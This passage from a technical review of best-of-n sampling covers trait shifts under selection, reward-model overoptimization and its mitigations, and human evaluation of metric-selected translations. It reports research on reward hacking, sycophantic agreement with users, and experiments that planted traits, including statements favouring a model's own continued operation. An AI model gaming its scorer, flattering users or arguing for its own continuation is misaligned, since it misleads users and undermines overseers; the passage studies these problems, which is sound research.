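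Finally, the same reward model both picked the answers and determined which ones won. This isolates the mathematics of selection from errors in the scorer, but a high win rate then shows only that the picked answers score well under that reward model. If that model scored agreement with users more highly, extra agreement would count as success. Whether a property is "off target" depends on how it relates to the score in the pool, and best-of-n cannot raise the score while holding constant a trait linked to it.

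### Political and moral traits

Few experiments directly test how best-of-n affects political or moral traits. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models tend to score left-leaning statements higher, but they scored prepared statements rather than sampled outputs. No one appears to have published an experiment that varies n with an ordinary language model and reward model and counts how many of the picked answers lean left or right.

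The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced a leaning. Gaebler and colleagues moved models to the political right by adjusting political weights in the scorer and training on the selected answers. Hahm and colleagues planted sexism, populism and militarism, one at a time, in their models' better answers. Best-of-n made all three more common, along with promotion of particular brands and statements in favour of the model's own continued operation. A language model judged whether each answer showed the political traits, which is less reliable than searching for a keyword. The experiments made the link between trait and quality strong by design, so the results are weak evidence of how large any shift would be in an ordinary system.

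They do, however, suggest how a shift could happen without a political reward model. Suppose a language model was trained on better arguments for a carbon tax than against one, and so writes better answers in favour. A scorer with no bias about carbon taxes would pick those answers more often.

To distinguish such a shift from one caused by the reward model's leaning, researchers would need to rate the quality of each side's sampled answers without using the reward model that picks among them. They would also need each prompt's base rate, which limits how far selection can move the output.

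### Subtracting a penalty

If a trait is unwanted, the simplest remedy is to subtract points from answers that have it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers. They combined its output with the reward:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,S(x,y)$$

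where $S$ is the sycophancy score and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They chose $\lambda$ so that the original reward still counted for more. Best-of-n with the new score returned less sycophantic answers in their tests on open reward models, among them UltraRM, which scored answers from OpenChat-3.5. The probe also worked on a dataset it had not seen in training.

A penalty that changes the winner lowers the original reward, barring ties, because the old winner had the highest score. Whether quality also falls depends on why the old winner scored so well. If the reward model was overrating flattery, losing those points doesn't make the answer worse. But where the better answers have the trait, as in Hahm and colleagues' pools, a penalty strong enough to remove the trait would select worse answers.

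Shapira and colleagues ask how small the penalty can be. They require only that optimisation does not make agreement more common than it was in the base distribution. For exponential reweighting with strength $\beta$, the smallest penalty that achieves this is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. They prove that, of all the distributions that meet the requirement, the one this penalty produces is closest in KL divergence to the result of unpenalised training.

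In the theory section's example of rare, excellent corrections, agreeing answers score 1, almost all the others score 0, and the rare corrections score 5. At β = 0.5, reweighting raises agreement from 20 to 27 per cent, and the formula gives a penalty of 0.79, which brings agreement back to 20 per cent. At β = 2, reweighting alone lowers agreement below its base rate, so the penalty is zero.

The same penalty would not change which answers best-of-n picks. With 0.79 points off, the agreeing answers score 0.21, which is still above 0, so they still rank first and best-of-16 still agrees 86 per cent of the time. A penalty just above 1 would rank every agreeing answer last and almost eliminate agreement. Real scores are more spread out, so the effect would usually be more gradual, but a developer who uses best-of-n still can't take the size of the penalty from the formula. The developer could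 instead sample pools of answers and increase the penalty until the picked answers agree no more often than ordinary ones.

Shapira and colleagues also describe practical difficulties. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. A single penalty for all prompts is easier to apply, but it guarantees only that agreement does not rise on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts. Any penalty needs a detector of agreement, and selection may favour answers that agree in ways the detector misses. The formula applies only where the user is wrong, which a system often cannot determine. If applied to every prompt, the penalty would also penalise answers that confirm a correct belief. Shapira and colleagues leave measuring the effect on quality to later work.

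### Changing the reward model

Another approach is to make the reward model less sensitive to irrelevant features. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward-modelling methods designed to do this. Under best-of-n, the planted trait spread almost exactly as before with all three, because the reward models still gave the better answers higher scores.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit an existing reward model without retraining it. Many reward models end with a simple step that multiplies an internal vector $h$, which represents the prompt and answer, by a vector of weights $w$ to give the score. The researchers estimate a direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as an attribute such as length increases. They then remove some of the weight in that direction:

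$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

With λ = 1, the new score no longer depends on the direction. For each attribute, they choose the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by at most two percentage points. The version in the table combines edits for up to four attributes, chosen for each dataset.

For the best-of-n test, Liu and colleagues used the original and edited versions of a Mistral-based reward model to choose from the same pools of answers, so any difference in the chosen answers came from the reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer's quality from 1 to 10 and separately judged whether it was unnecessarily long.

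| Language model | n | Quality, original | Quality, edited | Too long, original | Too long, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 | 4.97 | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 65% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 70% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 72% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 74% | 62% |

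The edited reward model picked answers that were 25 to 45 words shorter on average, with no loss of judged quality in any row. Most of the quality gains are too small to mean much. Unnecessary length is itself a fault, so reducing it need not lower quality. The same may not hold for a trait that comes with better answers. The table also starts at n = 16, so it shows how the two scorers differ but not whether either one picks longer answers than ordinary sampling would produce.

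Evidence that the edits reduce sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 6 per cent of the Llama model's answers to be sycophantic before training, 11 per cent after training with the original reward model, and 3 per cent after training with the edited one. The Qwen model's rate went from 6 per cent to 8 per cent with the original and to 4 per cent with the edited version. These percentages come from 100 test prompts, so one percentage point is a single answer. An edit aimed only at sycophancy can also make a reward model worse. When Liu and colleagues applied one to the same Mistral-based reward model, its accuracy fell slightly on all three of their benchmarks, although the same type of edit improved a Llama-based reward model by 3 to 11.5 percentage points.

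## Experiments: when more samples make answers worse

As n grows, the highest score in the pool tends to rise. The quality of the chosen answer usually improves at first too, but can then level off or fall. Researchers call the score that best-of-n uses the *proxy reward*, and the quality it is meant to measure the *true reward*. A fall in the true reward as n grows is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

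### The winner's curse

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that best-of-n suffers from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and the top answer in a large pool tends to be both good and overrated.

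Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The table gives averages for the picked answer.

| n | Score | True quality | Scorer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

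The score rises by twice the improvement that users get, but that improvement never reverses. Gao and colleagues prove that, with errors of this kind, true quality rises by a fixed fraction of the increase in score. The fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and the errors. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, the fraction would be a fifth. Such errors make selection less useful but not harmful, so they cannot explain why the true reward sometimes falls.

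The true reward falls only if the answers at the very top of the ranking are worse than those slightly below. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. Best-of-n with a large pool may then pick answers longer than any in the training data, even though extra length doesn't help beyond that range.

Such a fault can be rare and still do a lot of damage. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its reward quantile, except that the top 1 per cent of answers are worthless. The average quality of the picked answer is then

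$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(0.99)^{n+1}$$

which rises from 0.49 for a single sample to 0.81 at n = 10, then falls to 0.51 at n = 64 and 0.08 at n = 256. A benchmark that compared random pairs of answers would find this scorer right about 98 per cent of the time.

Faulty answers can also reach the top of the ranking when they don't form a distinct group. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, on problems whose answers are either right or wrong, accuracy can fall as more samples are drawn if the scores of wrong answers vary widely. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones among scores above 1, by 50 to 31. Above 2 they are equally common, and above 4 there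 are 17 wrong answers for every correct one. The highest-scoring answer is therefore likely to be correct in a small pool but wrong in a very large one, even though correct answers score higher on average.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring how the true reward changes with n would take a very large number of human ratings. In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Each proxy picked among answers sampled from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and the large reward model scored the picks.

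The true reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured it relative to the average ordinary answer and fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the gains shrink. They chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

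The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Because KL divergence grows slowly with n, a small shift in the peak greatly changes the best number of samples. A peak at d = 2 corresponds to about 150 samples, and a peak at d = 3 to about 22,000. The gain falls slowly past the peak. If the peak were at 150 samples, best-of-1,000 would still achieve 95 per cent of the maximum gain.

Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so their gains shrank more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion one because its answers were already better without it. The true reward of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute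 the eventual decline mainly to selection choosing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

The design measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, so it misses cases where human labels differ from what people want. For instance, raters may choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble each other, so their results might not carry over to human judges.

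### More data, noisier labels and steeper falls

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. It proves that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence from the base distribution, $M$ is the number of comparisons used for training, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on how hard the system selects or on how much the data can reveal about the answers, whichever is smaller. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder can't raise the limit.

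The returns to data diminish quickly. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 14 per cent. However, ten times as much relevant data also justifies a pool of answers roughly ten times as large, because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. The proof assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve and are independent across answers.

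The accompanying experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, and the logarithm alone explained 99.0 per cent. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that peak reward grows slowly with M than that it follows the square-root formula exactly.

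Noisy labels can make best-of-n peak at a smaller n. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, cite an experiment in which a quarter of the labels were wrong and best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16. In their own tests, it got worse beyond n = 32 when the reward model had little training data.

The decline can also be much steeper than in Gao and colleagues' curve. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an open reward model to choose among answers sampled from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy peaked at 17.3 per cent and fell to 1.7 per cent at n = 512. A reward model used far outside its training data can apparently rank wrong answers first almost every time.

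How serious overoptimization looks also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) divides the shortfall of best-of-n into a part caused by errors in the proxy, which grows with n, and a part caused by not having sampled a good enough answer. Earlier work measured average true reward and concluded that best-of-n should be replaced with more sophisticated methods. The paper argues that this conclusion may be overstated, because win rate is often the more natural goal. But win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as a slightly worse one, so it can hide rare answers that do serious harm.

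### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues formally define the peak. They consider selection methods with an adjustable strength, such as n in best-of-n, where greater strength increases both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if there is a strength beyond which the true reward is always lower than it was at that strength, which they call the hacking threshold. (They define the threshold as the largest such strength, but every point on a falling curve qualifies, so the peak is the smallest.) In the example where 1 per cent of answers are worthless, the threshold is about ten samples.

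They also state a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as the pool grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who has seen quality rise and then start to fall can therefore safely ignore all larger pools.

The theorem is false as stated, and a counterexample meets all its conditions. Let the true reward at quantile $u$ be

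$$r(u) = 0.05 + 0.05u - 0.1u^{10} + 0.144u^{100}$$

The true reward rises to 0.08 at the 0.72 quantile, falls to 0.03 at the 0.97 quantile, and reaches 0.144 at the top. A reward model might produce this pattern if it overrated a large group of padded answers but ranked a few excellent ones above them. Under best-of-n, the average of $u^k$, where $u$ is the quantile, is $n/(n+k)$, which makes the expected true reward easy to calculate.

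| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.081 |

The true reward changes direction twice, at n = 2 and at n = 20. Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for predicting the shape of this curve from the slope of $r$ at the bottom and top of the ranking. Both slopes are positive here, so the rule wrongly predicts steady improvement.

The mistake is in how the proof uses a classical result about sign changes. The result applies to a fixed function averaged over a changing distribution, but the function in the proof changes with n as well. Adding a condition repairs the theorem for best-of-n. If $f(n)$ is the expected true reward and $r$ is smooth, integration by parts gives

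$$f(n+1) - f(n) = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,r'(u)\,du$$

Here $(1-u)\,r'(u)$ does not depend on $n$, so the classical result applies. It follows that $f$ changes direction at most as many times as $r$ does. The theorem therefore holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises.

The weight $u^n(1-u)$ in the formula is greatest at $u = n/(n+1)$, so the effect of one more sample depends mostly on the slope near the middle of the ranking when n = 1, near the 0.95 quantile when n = 20, and near the 0.99 quantile when n = 100. Even if the condition holds for every prompt, it can fail for an average over prompts, because prompts can turn at different points.

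### Choosing the pool size

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak, which requires knowing where it is. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates this from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds the n at which the expected true reward stops changing:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

In the example where 1 per cent of answers are worthless, the solution is about n = 9.5. In the counterexample, the equation has two solutions, and the one near n = 20 is the worst possible choice. A developer can avoid that choice by using the same scores to calculate the expected true reward at every n and picking the n where it is highest.

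HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration, and these can come from people or from a judge model too expensive to use on every request. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that it needs a true score for every sampled answer in the calibration set and doesn't estimate uncertainty. Their own method chooses n from logged data in which only some answers have true scores, and it gives error bounds for several values of n at once.

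*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that uses the shape of the proxy score distribution to estimate the risk of sampling too much, so it needs no true scores. The rule works only if the proxy scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. The paper leaves open what to do when wrong answers score higher on average, which is when a developer would most need a warning.

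### Softening the choice

Another approach is to keep a large pool but not always return the answer with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing the answer at random from the pool, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(y_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the scores affect which answer is chosen. When $\tau$ is near zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and when it is very high, every answer in the pool is equally likely to be chosen.

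In the pool of five answers about compulsory voting, ordinary best-of-n always returned E, which agreed with the user. Soft best-of-n with τ = 0.25 would return E 88 per cent of the time and one of the three answers in favour of compulsory voting 4 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, these figures would be 39 and 40 per cent. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n depends on the size of the scores, so doubling them all would have the same effect as halving τ.

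At a fixed temperature, adding samples brings the output closer to the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward, the same target as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the target and the output is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)$$

Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 3 samples at τ = 1, 132 at τ = 0.25 and about 55,000 at τ = 0.1. Enlarging the pool therefore no longer strengthens selection without limit, but the target can still be too strong if the temperature is too low.

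Finding a good temperature also requires true scores. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a large pool, the true reward stops improving when proxy and true reward are no longer correlated among the returned answers. They tested this on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. Their proxy was correct except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed its relation to quality. When the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, the best temperature gave a true reward about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

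A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger reward model, to choose from up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimization occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak true reward and stayed there. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the scores and returned an ordinary sample. These proxies were tiny by current standards, so the test shows that soft best-of-n can work but not how often a production system would need it.

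Khalaf and colleagues also propose setting the pool size to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, then applying ordinary best-of-n. The result is almost identical to reweighting answers by an exponential of their reward quantile, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 nats. The method has one setting to tune instead of two.

### Penalties for unusual answers

Instead of weakening the choice, a developer can subtract points from answers that the scorer is likely to have misjudged. Jinnai and colleagues assume that these are the answers least like the rest of the pool. They therefore add the MBR score to the reward:

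$$R(x,y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} u(y',y)$$

With β = 0 this is best-of-n, and with a very large β it is MBR selection. Penalising answers with low probability under the language model mostly failed to improve on best-of-n. Two sentences that differ only in a contraction can have very different probabilities, even though a similarity measure scores them as nearly the same.

The compulsory-voting pool shows how this can change an opinion. E has the highest reward, 2.0, but a mean similarity of only 0.30, whereas D has a reward of 1.4 and a similarity of 0.50. Once β exceeds 3, the system returns D, the neutral answer. The similarity term is meant to guard against scoring errors, but here it rules out E, the answer that agreed with the user, whether or not E was scored correctly.

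Jinnai and colleagues used a stronger reward model as the true reward, and no people judged the results. The combined rule beat both best-of-n and MBR selection in most settings. They chose β using the true reward on 1,000 development prompts, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the dataset and proxy. A later check suggested that about ten prompts would have been enough. The number of similarity comparisons grows with the square of n.

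Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, tested the rule with five proxies. The table gives their results on harmlessness prompts, with 128 answers per prompt. Each percentage is a win rate against best-of-n, measured by the stronger reward model, so 50 per cent means no difference.

| Proxy | Rank correlation with true reward | Ordinary sample | MBR selection | Best-of-n with MBR term |
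|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 40.8% | 52.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 49.9% |

With the weakest proxy reward model, best-of-n was slightly worse than returning a random answer, and adding the MBR term helped a lot. With the best proxy, the term made no difference. On the two other datasets, where the proxies were mostly more accurate, the win rate stayed between 49.0 and 52.5 per cent. The term therefore helps mainly when the proxy is poor.

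Ichihara and colleagues also explain why such penalties might work. They prove that a randomised version of the rule maximises the reward under the worst scoring errors, assuming that the errors stay within certain limits and are similar for similar answers. But the proof does not cover the ordinary version, and the randomised one did no better in the tests. Penalties based on probability have a similar guarantee but did not help, which they suggest is because the actual errors were larger than the theory allows.

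A much simpler penalty did about as well. It subtracts an amount inversely proportional to an answer's length, which favours longer answers. Its win rates ranged from 49.9 to 54.8 per cent across all datasets and proxies. If the reward model used as the judge also gives long answers higher scores, some of this improvement may reflect a bias that both models share.

Yu and colleagues use a different sign that the scorer may be wrong. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those in its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. The method, which they call caution, is a form of what reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two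 harder sets.

| Test | Selection by | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

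Adding the penalty reduced the decline on all three tests. On the two harder tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model completely and returning the most typical answer.

Training the network requires only prompts and sampled answers, not true scores. But the best weight for the penalty depends on how reliable the reward model is, so a developer still needs some correct answers to choose the weight. On GSM8K with n = 512, accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent or higher for any weight between 0.6 and 1 (the penalty alone).

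In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Unlike typical answers, the solution also lacked the required format for the final answer, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. On a contested question, an answer may be unusual only because it expresses a less common opinion, and the penalty would count against it in the same way.

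### A trait can shift before quality falls

Stopping at the quality peak prevents overoptimization, but it doesn't keep expressed values the same. Two earlier examples together illustrate this, the scorer that ranks answers correctly except for the worthless top 1 per cent and the trait whose chance is 0.4u at quantile u.

| n | True quality | Trait rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 30% |
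| 10 | 0.81 | 36% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 39% |
| 256 | 0.08 | 40% |

A perfectly calibrated system would use about ten samples, but by then the trait would already have risen four-fifths as far as it could. Going from 10 samples to 256 would ruin quality and barely change the trait further. In the first example, with independent scoring errors, quality never falls, so a rule to stop when it falls would never take effect. Even a scorer that makes no errors can spread a trait when the better answers carry it, as happened with Hahm and colleagues' planted keyword.

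Most of the experiments above used a reward model as the source of true reward. If that model, like the proxy, gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, using HedgeTune to choose the pool size will increase agreement. So will using that model's scores to tune a temperature or penalty.

Developers can address this by measuring the trait rate separately on the calibration answers and setting a limit on it. In the example, a limit of 30 per cent would allow only three samples and reduce quality from 0.81 to 0.72.

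## Human evaluation: translations chosen by a metric

Most experiments on overoptimization used a second reward model instead of human judges. Translation researchers have more often paid professional translators to judge the outputs an automatic metric picked. These raters can check each translation against a source text. A translation that changes 1970 to 1980 is wrong whatever the rater thinks of the subject, whereas two raters can disagree about compulsory voting without either being mistaken. Translation therefore provides the most direct evidence of what people get when a system selects outputs by a learned score, although most of it concerns quality, not opinions.

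### How raters score a translation

The main method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a rater marks every error in a translation with a category and a severity. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, so a lower total is better. The categories separate accuracy (whether the translation means what the source means) from fluency (whether it reads well). In the data for most reward models, a rater only marks the better of two answers, so there is no record of which quality decided the choice.

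BLEU and chrF count the words or strings of characters that a translation shares with a reference. Neural metrics such as BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are trained on human ratings, which makes them similar to reward models. CometKiwi and MetricX-QE are quality estimation metrics, which score a translation against the source text without a reference.

Most of these studies compare the selected translation with one produced by greedy decoding or beam search. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search extends several partial translations at once to find a sentence with a high overall probability. Both baselines are harder to beat than an ordinary sample. When Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT and a human reference to rank 1,000 sampled translations of each sentence, the beam search translation had a median rank of 181. So selection can improve on ordinary sampling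 and still produce a worse translation than the baseline.

### Early success, and a blind spot for numbers

In 2021, Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 translations per sentence and applied MBR selection, which returns the candidate most similar on average to the rest of the pool. Nine professional translators marked the errors. From English to German, measuring similarity with BLEURT lowered the error score from 2.03 for beam search to 1.66. The number of major errors from words that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98. From German to English, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.27, which could be due to chance. Measuring similarity with chrF gave slightly worse results than beam search in both directions.

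Two of their smaller experiments suggested problems with selecting translations by metric. One repeated the English-to-German test with a weaker translation model. Selection with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. This is an early example of *metric bias*, the amount by which a metric overstates the quality of outputs selected using that metric or a similar one.

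The other experiment used quality estimation metrics to rerank the samples from the stronger model. Translators rated the output of beam search at 4.47 and of MBR selection with BLEURT at 4.67, but the output of reranking with two versions of COMET-QE at only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the top-ranked translations were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR selection, unlike reranking, rejects such translations because they don't resemble the other samples.

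Choosing the translation that most resembles the others protects only against differences that the metric detects. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) applied MBR selection to pools of 100 translations between English and German and compared the chosen translations by hand. With COMET as the utility, several had a wrong number or name even though most of the pool had it right. In one, a musician left a band in 1980, not in 1970 as in the source. Amrhein and Sennrich then checked every number in the chosen translations, ignoring harmless differences such as "15:00" for "3 pm".

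| Utility | Numbers with a genuine error |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations and measured how far the average similarity to the pool fell. In German translations, replacing one digit in a number lowered the average by 0.011 under the 2020 version of COMET, compared with 0.180 for replacing one letter in an ordinary noun. Even when most of the pool had the right year, a candidate with the wrong year could therefore outscore one with the right year by being 0.02 better in any other respect.

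The metric was also less sensitive to numbers than to nouns when the researchers replaced the pool of samples with two human translations, so poor samples were not the main cause of the errors. Retraining COMET on about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names, each given a lower score, reduced the errors. But the translations it chose still matched the source's numbers less well than those chosen by BLEU in both translation directions.

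Amrhein and Sennrich also noticed some polarity errors, where a translation reverses a statement, but did not count them. These errors matter more for expressed values than wrong dates do, because a reversed statement can make a speaker appear to take the opposite side of a dispute.

### One metric and 128 samples

Translation models then improved a great deal. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, excluding very improbable tokens. They tried twelve metrics for MBR selection and five quality estimation metrics for reranking, then scored every result with many metrics on 14 language pairs. The table gives some of the averages. Lower is better for MetricX, which measures error, and higher is better for the other metrics.

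| Chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 18.1 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 17.6 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 23.2 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 27.1 |

The translations chosen by each metric in the rows score well on that metric, as expected. The XCOMET-XXL column is more worrying, because researchers had often assumed that they could choose with one metric and evaluate fairly with another. Someone who chose translations with MetricX and checked them with XCOMET-XXL would have found a clear improvement.

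Kovacs and colleagues had professional raters mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Malayalam and Hindi, and Chinese into English. The same rater judged every version of a passage, so that a strict rater could not penalise one method more than another. The raters generally found translations selected by a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding. In four cases they found them significantly worse, including MBR selection with MetricX from Chinese to English, which other neural metrics had rated significantly better than greedy decoding.

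The error categories help explain the failure. The next table gives average error points for Chinese-to-English translations of two kinds of text. The ensemble, described below, combines several metrics.

| Text | Chosen by | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reviews | Greedy decoding | 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| | MetricX | 2.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| | Ensemble | 1.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.06 |
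| Manuals | Greedy decoding | 1.38 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.70 |
| | MetricX | 2.19 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 2.60 |
| | Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 1.58 |

In the reviews, selection with MetricX more than halved the fluency errors and almost doubled the accuracy errors. Accuracy fell in most of the six language pairs, while fluency generally improved in the pairs with plenty of training data. One exception was English-to-German user reviews, where translations selected with MetricX had far fewer accuracy errors than greedy decoding (0.89 points compared with 2.32) but more style and terminology errors. Kovacs and colleagues found no clear link between text type and the result.

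### The seller who was out of stock

One of their examples comes from a Chinese customer review. The customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence means roughly "The seller says not yet, it can ship in the afternoon". MBR selection with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL returned a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy, equivalent to two major errors.

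| Translation of the seller's reply | Chosen by | Accuracy points | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet, ships in the afternoon | Greedy decoding | 0 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Not in stock yet | MetricX and XCOMET-XXL | 10 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Not ready yet | CometKiwi23-XXL | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The mistranslation reads as natural English and gives a plausible but made-up reason for the delay. MetricX scored it only 0.005 better than the version with "not ready yet", which the rater accepted, but even a margin that small is enough for it to be selected. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 both scored the mistranslation well below the greedy translation.

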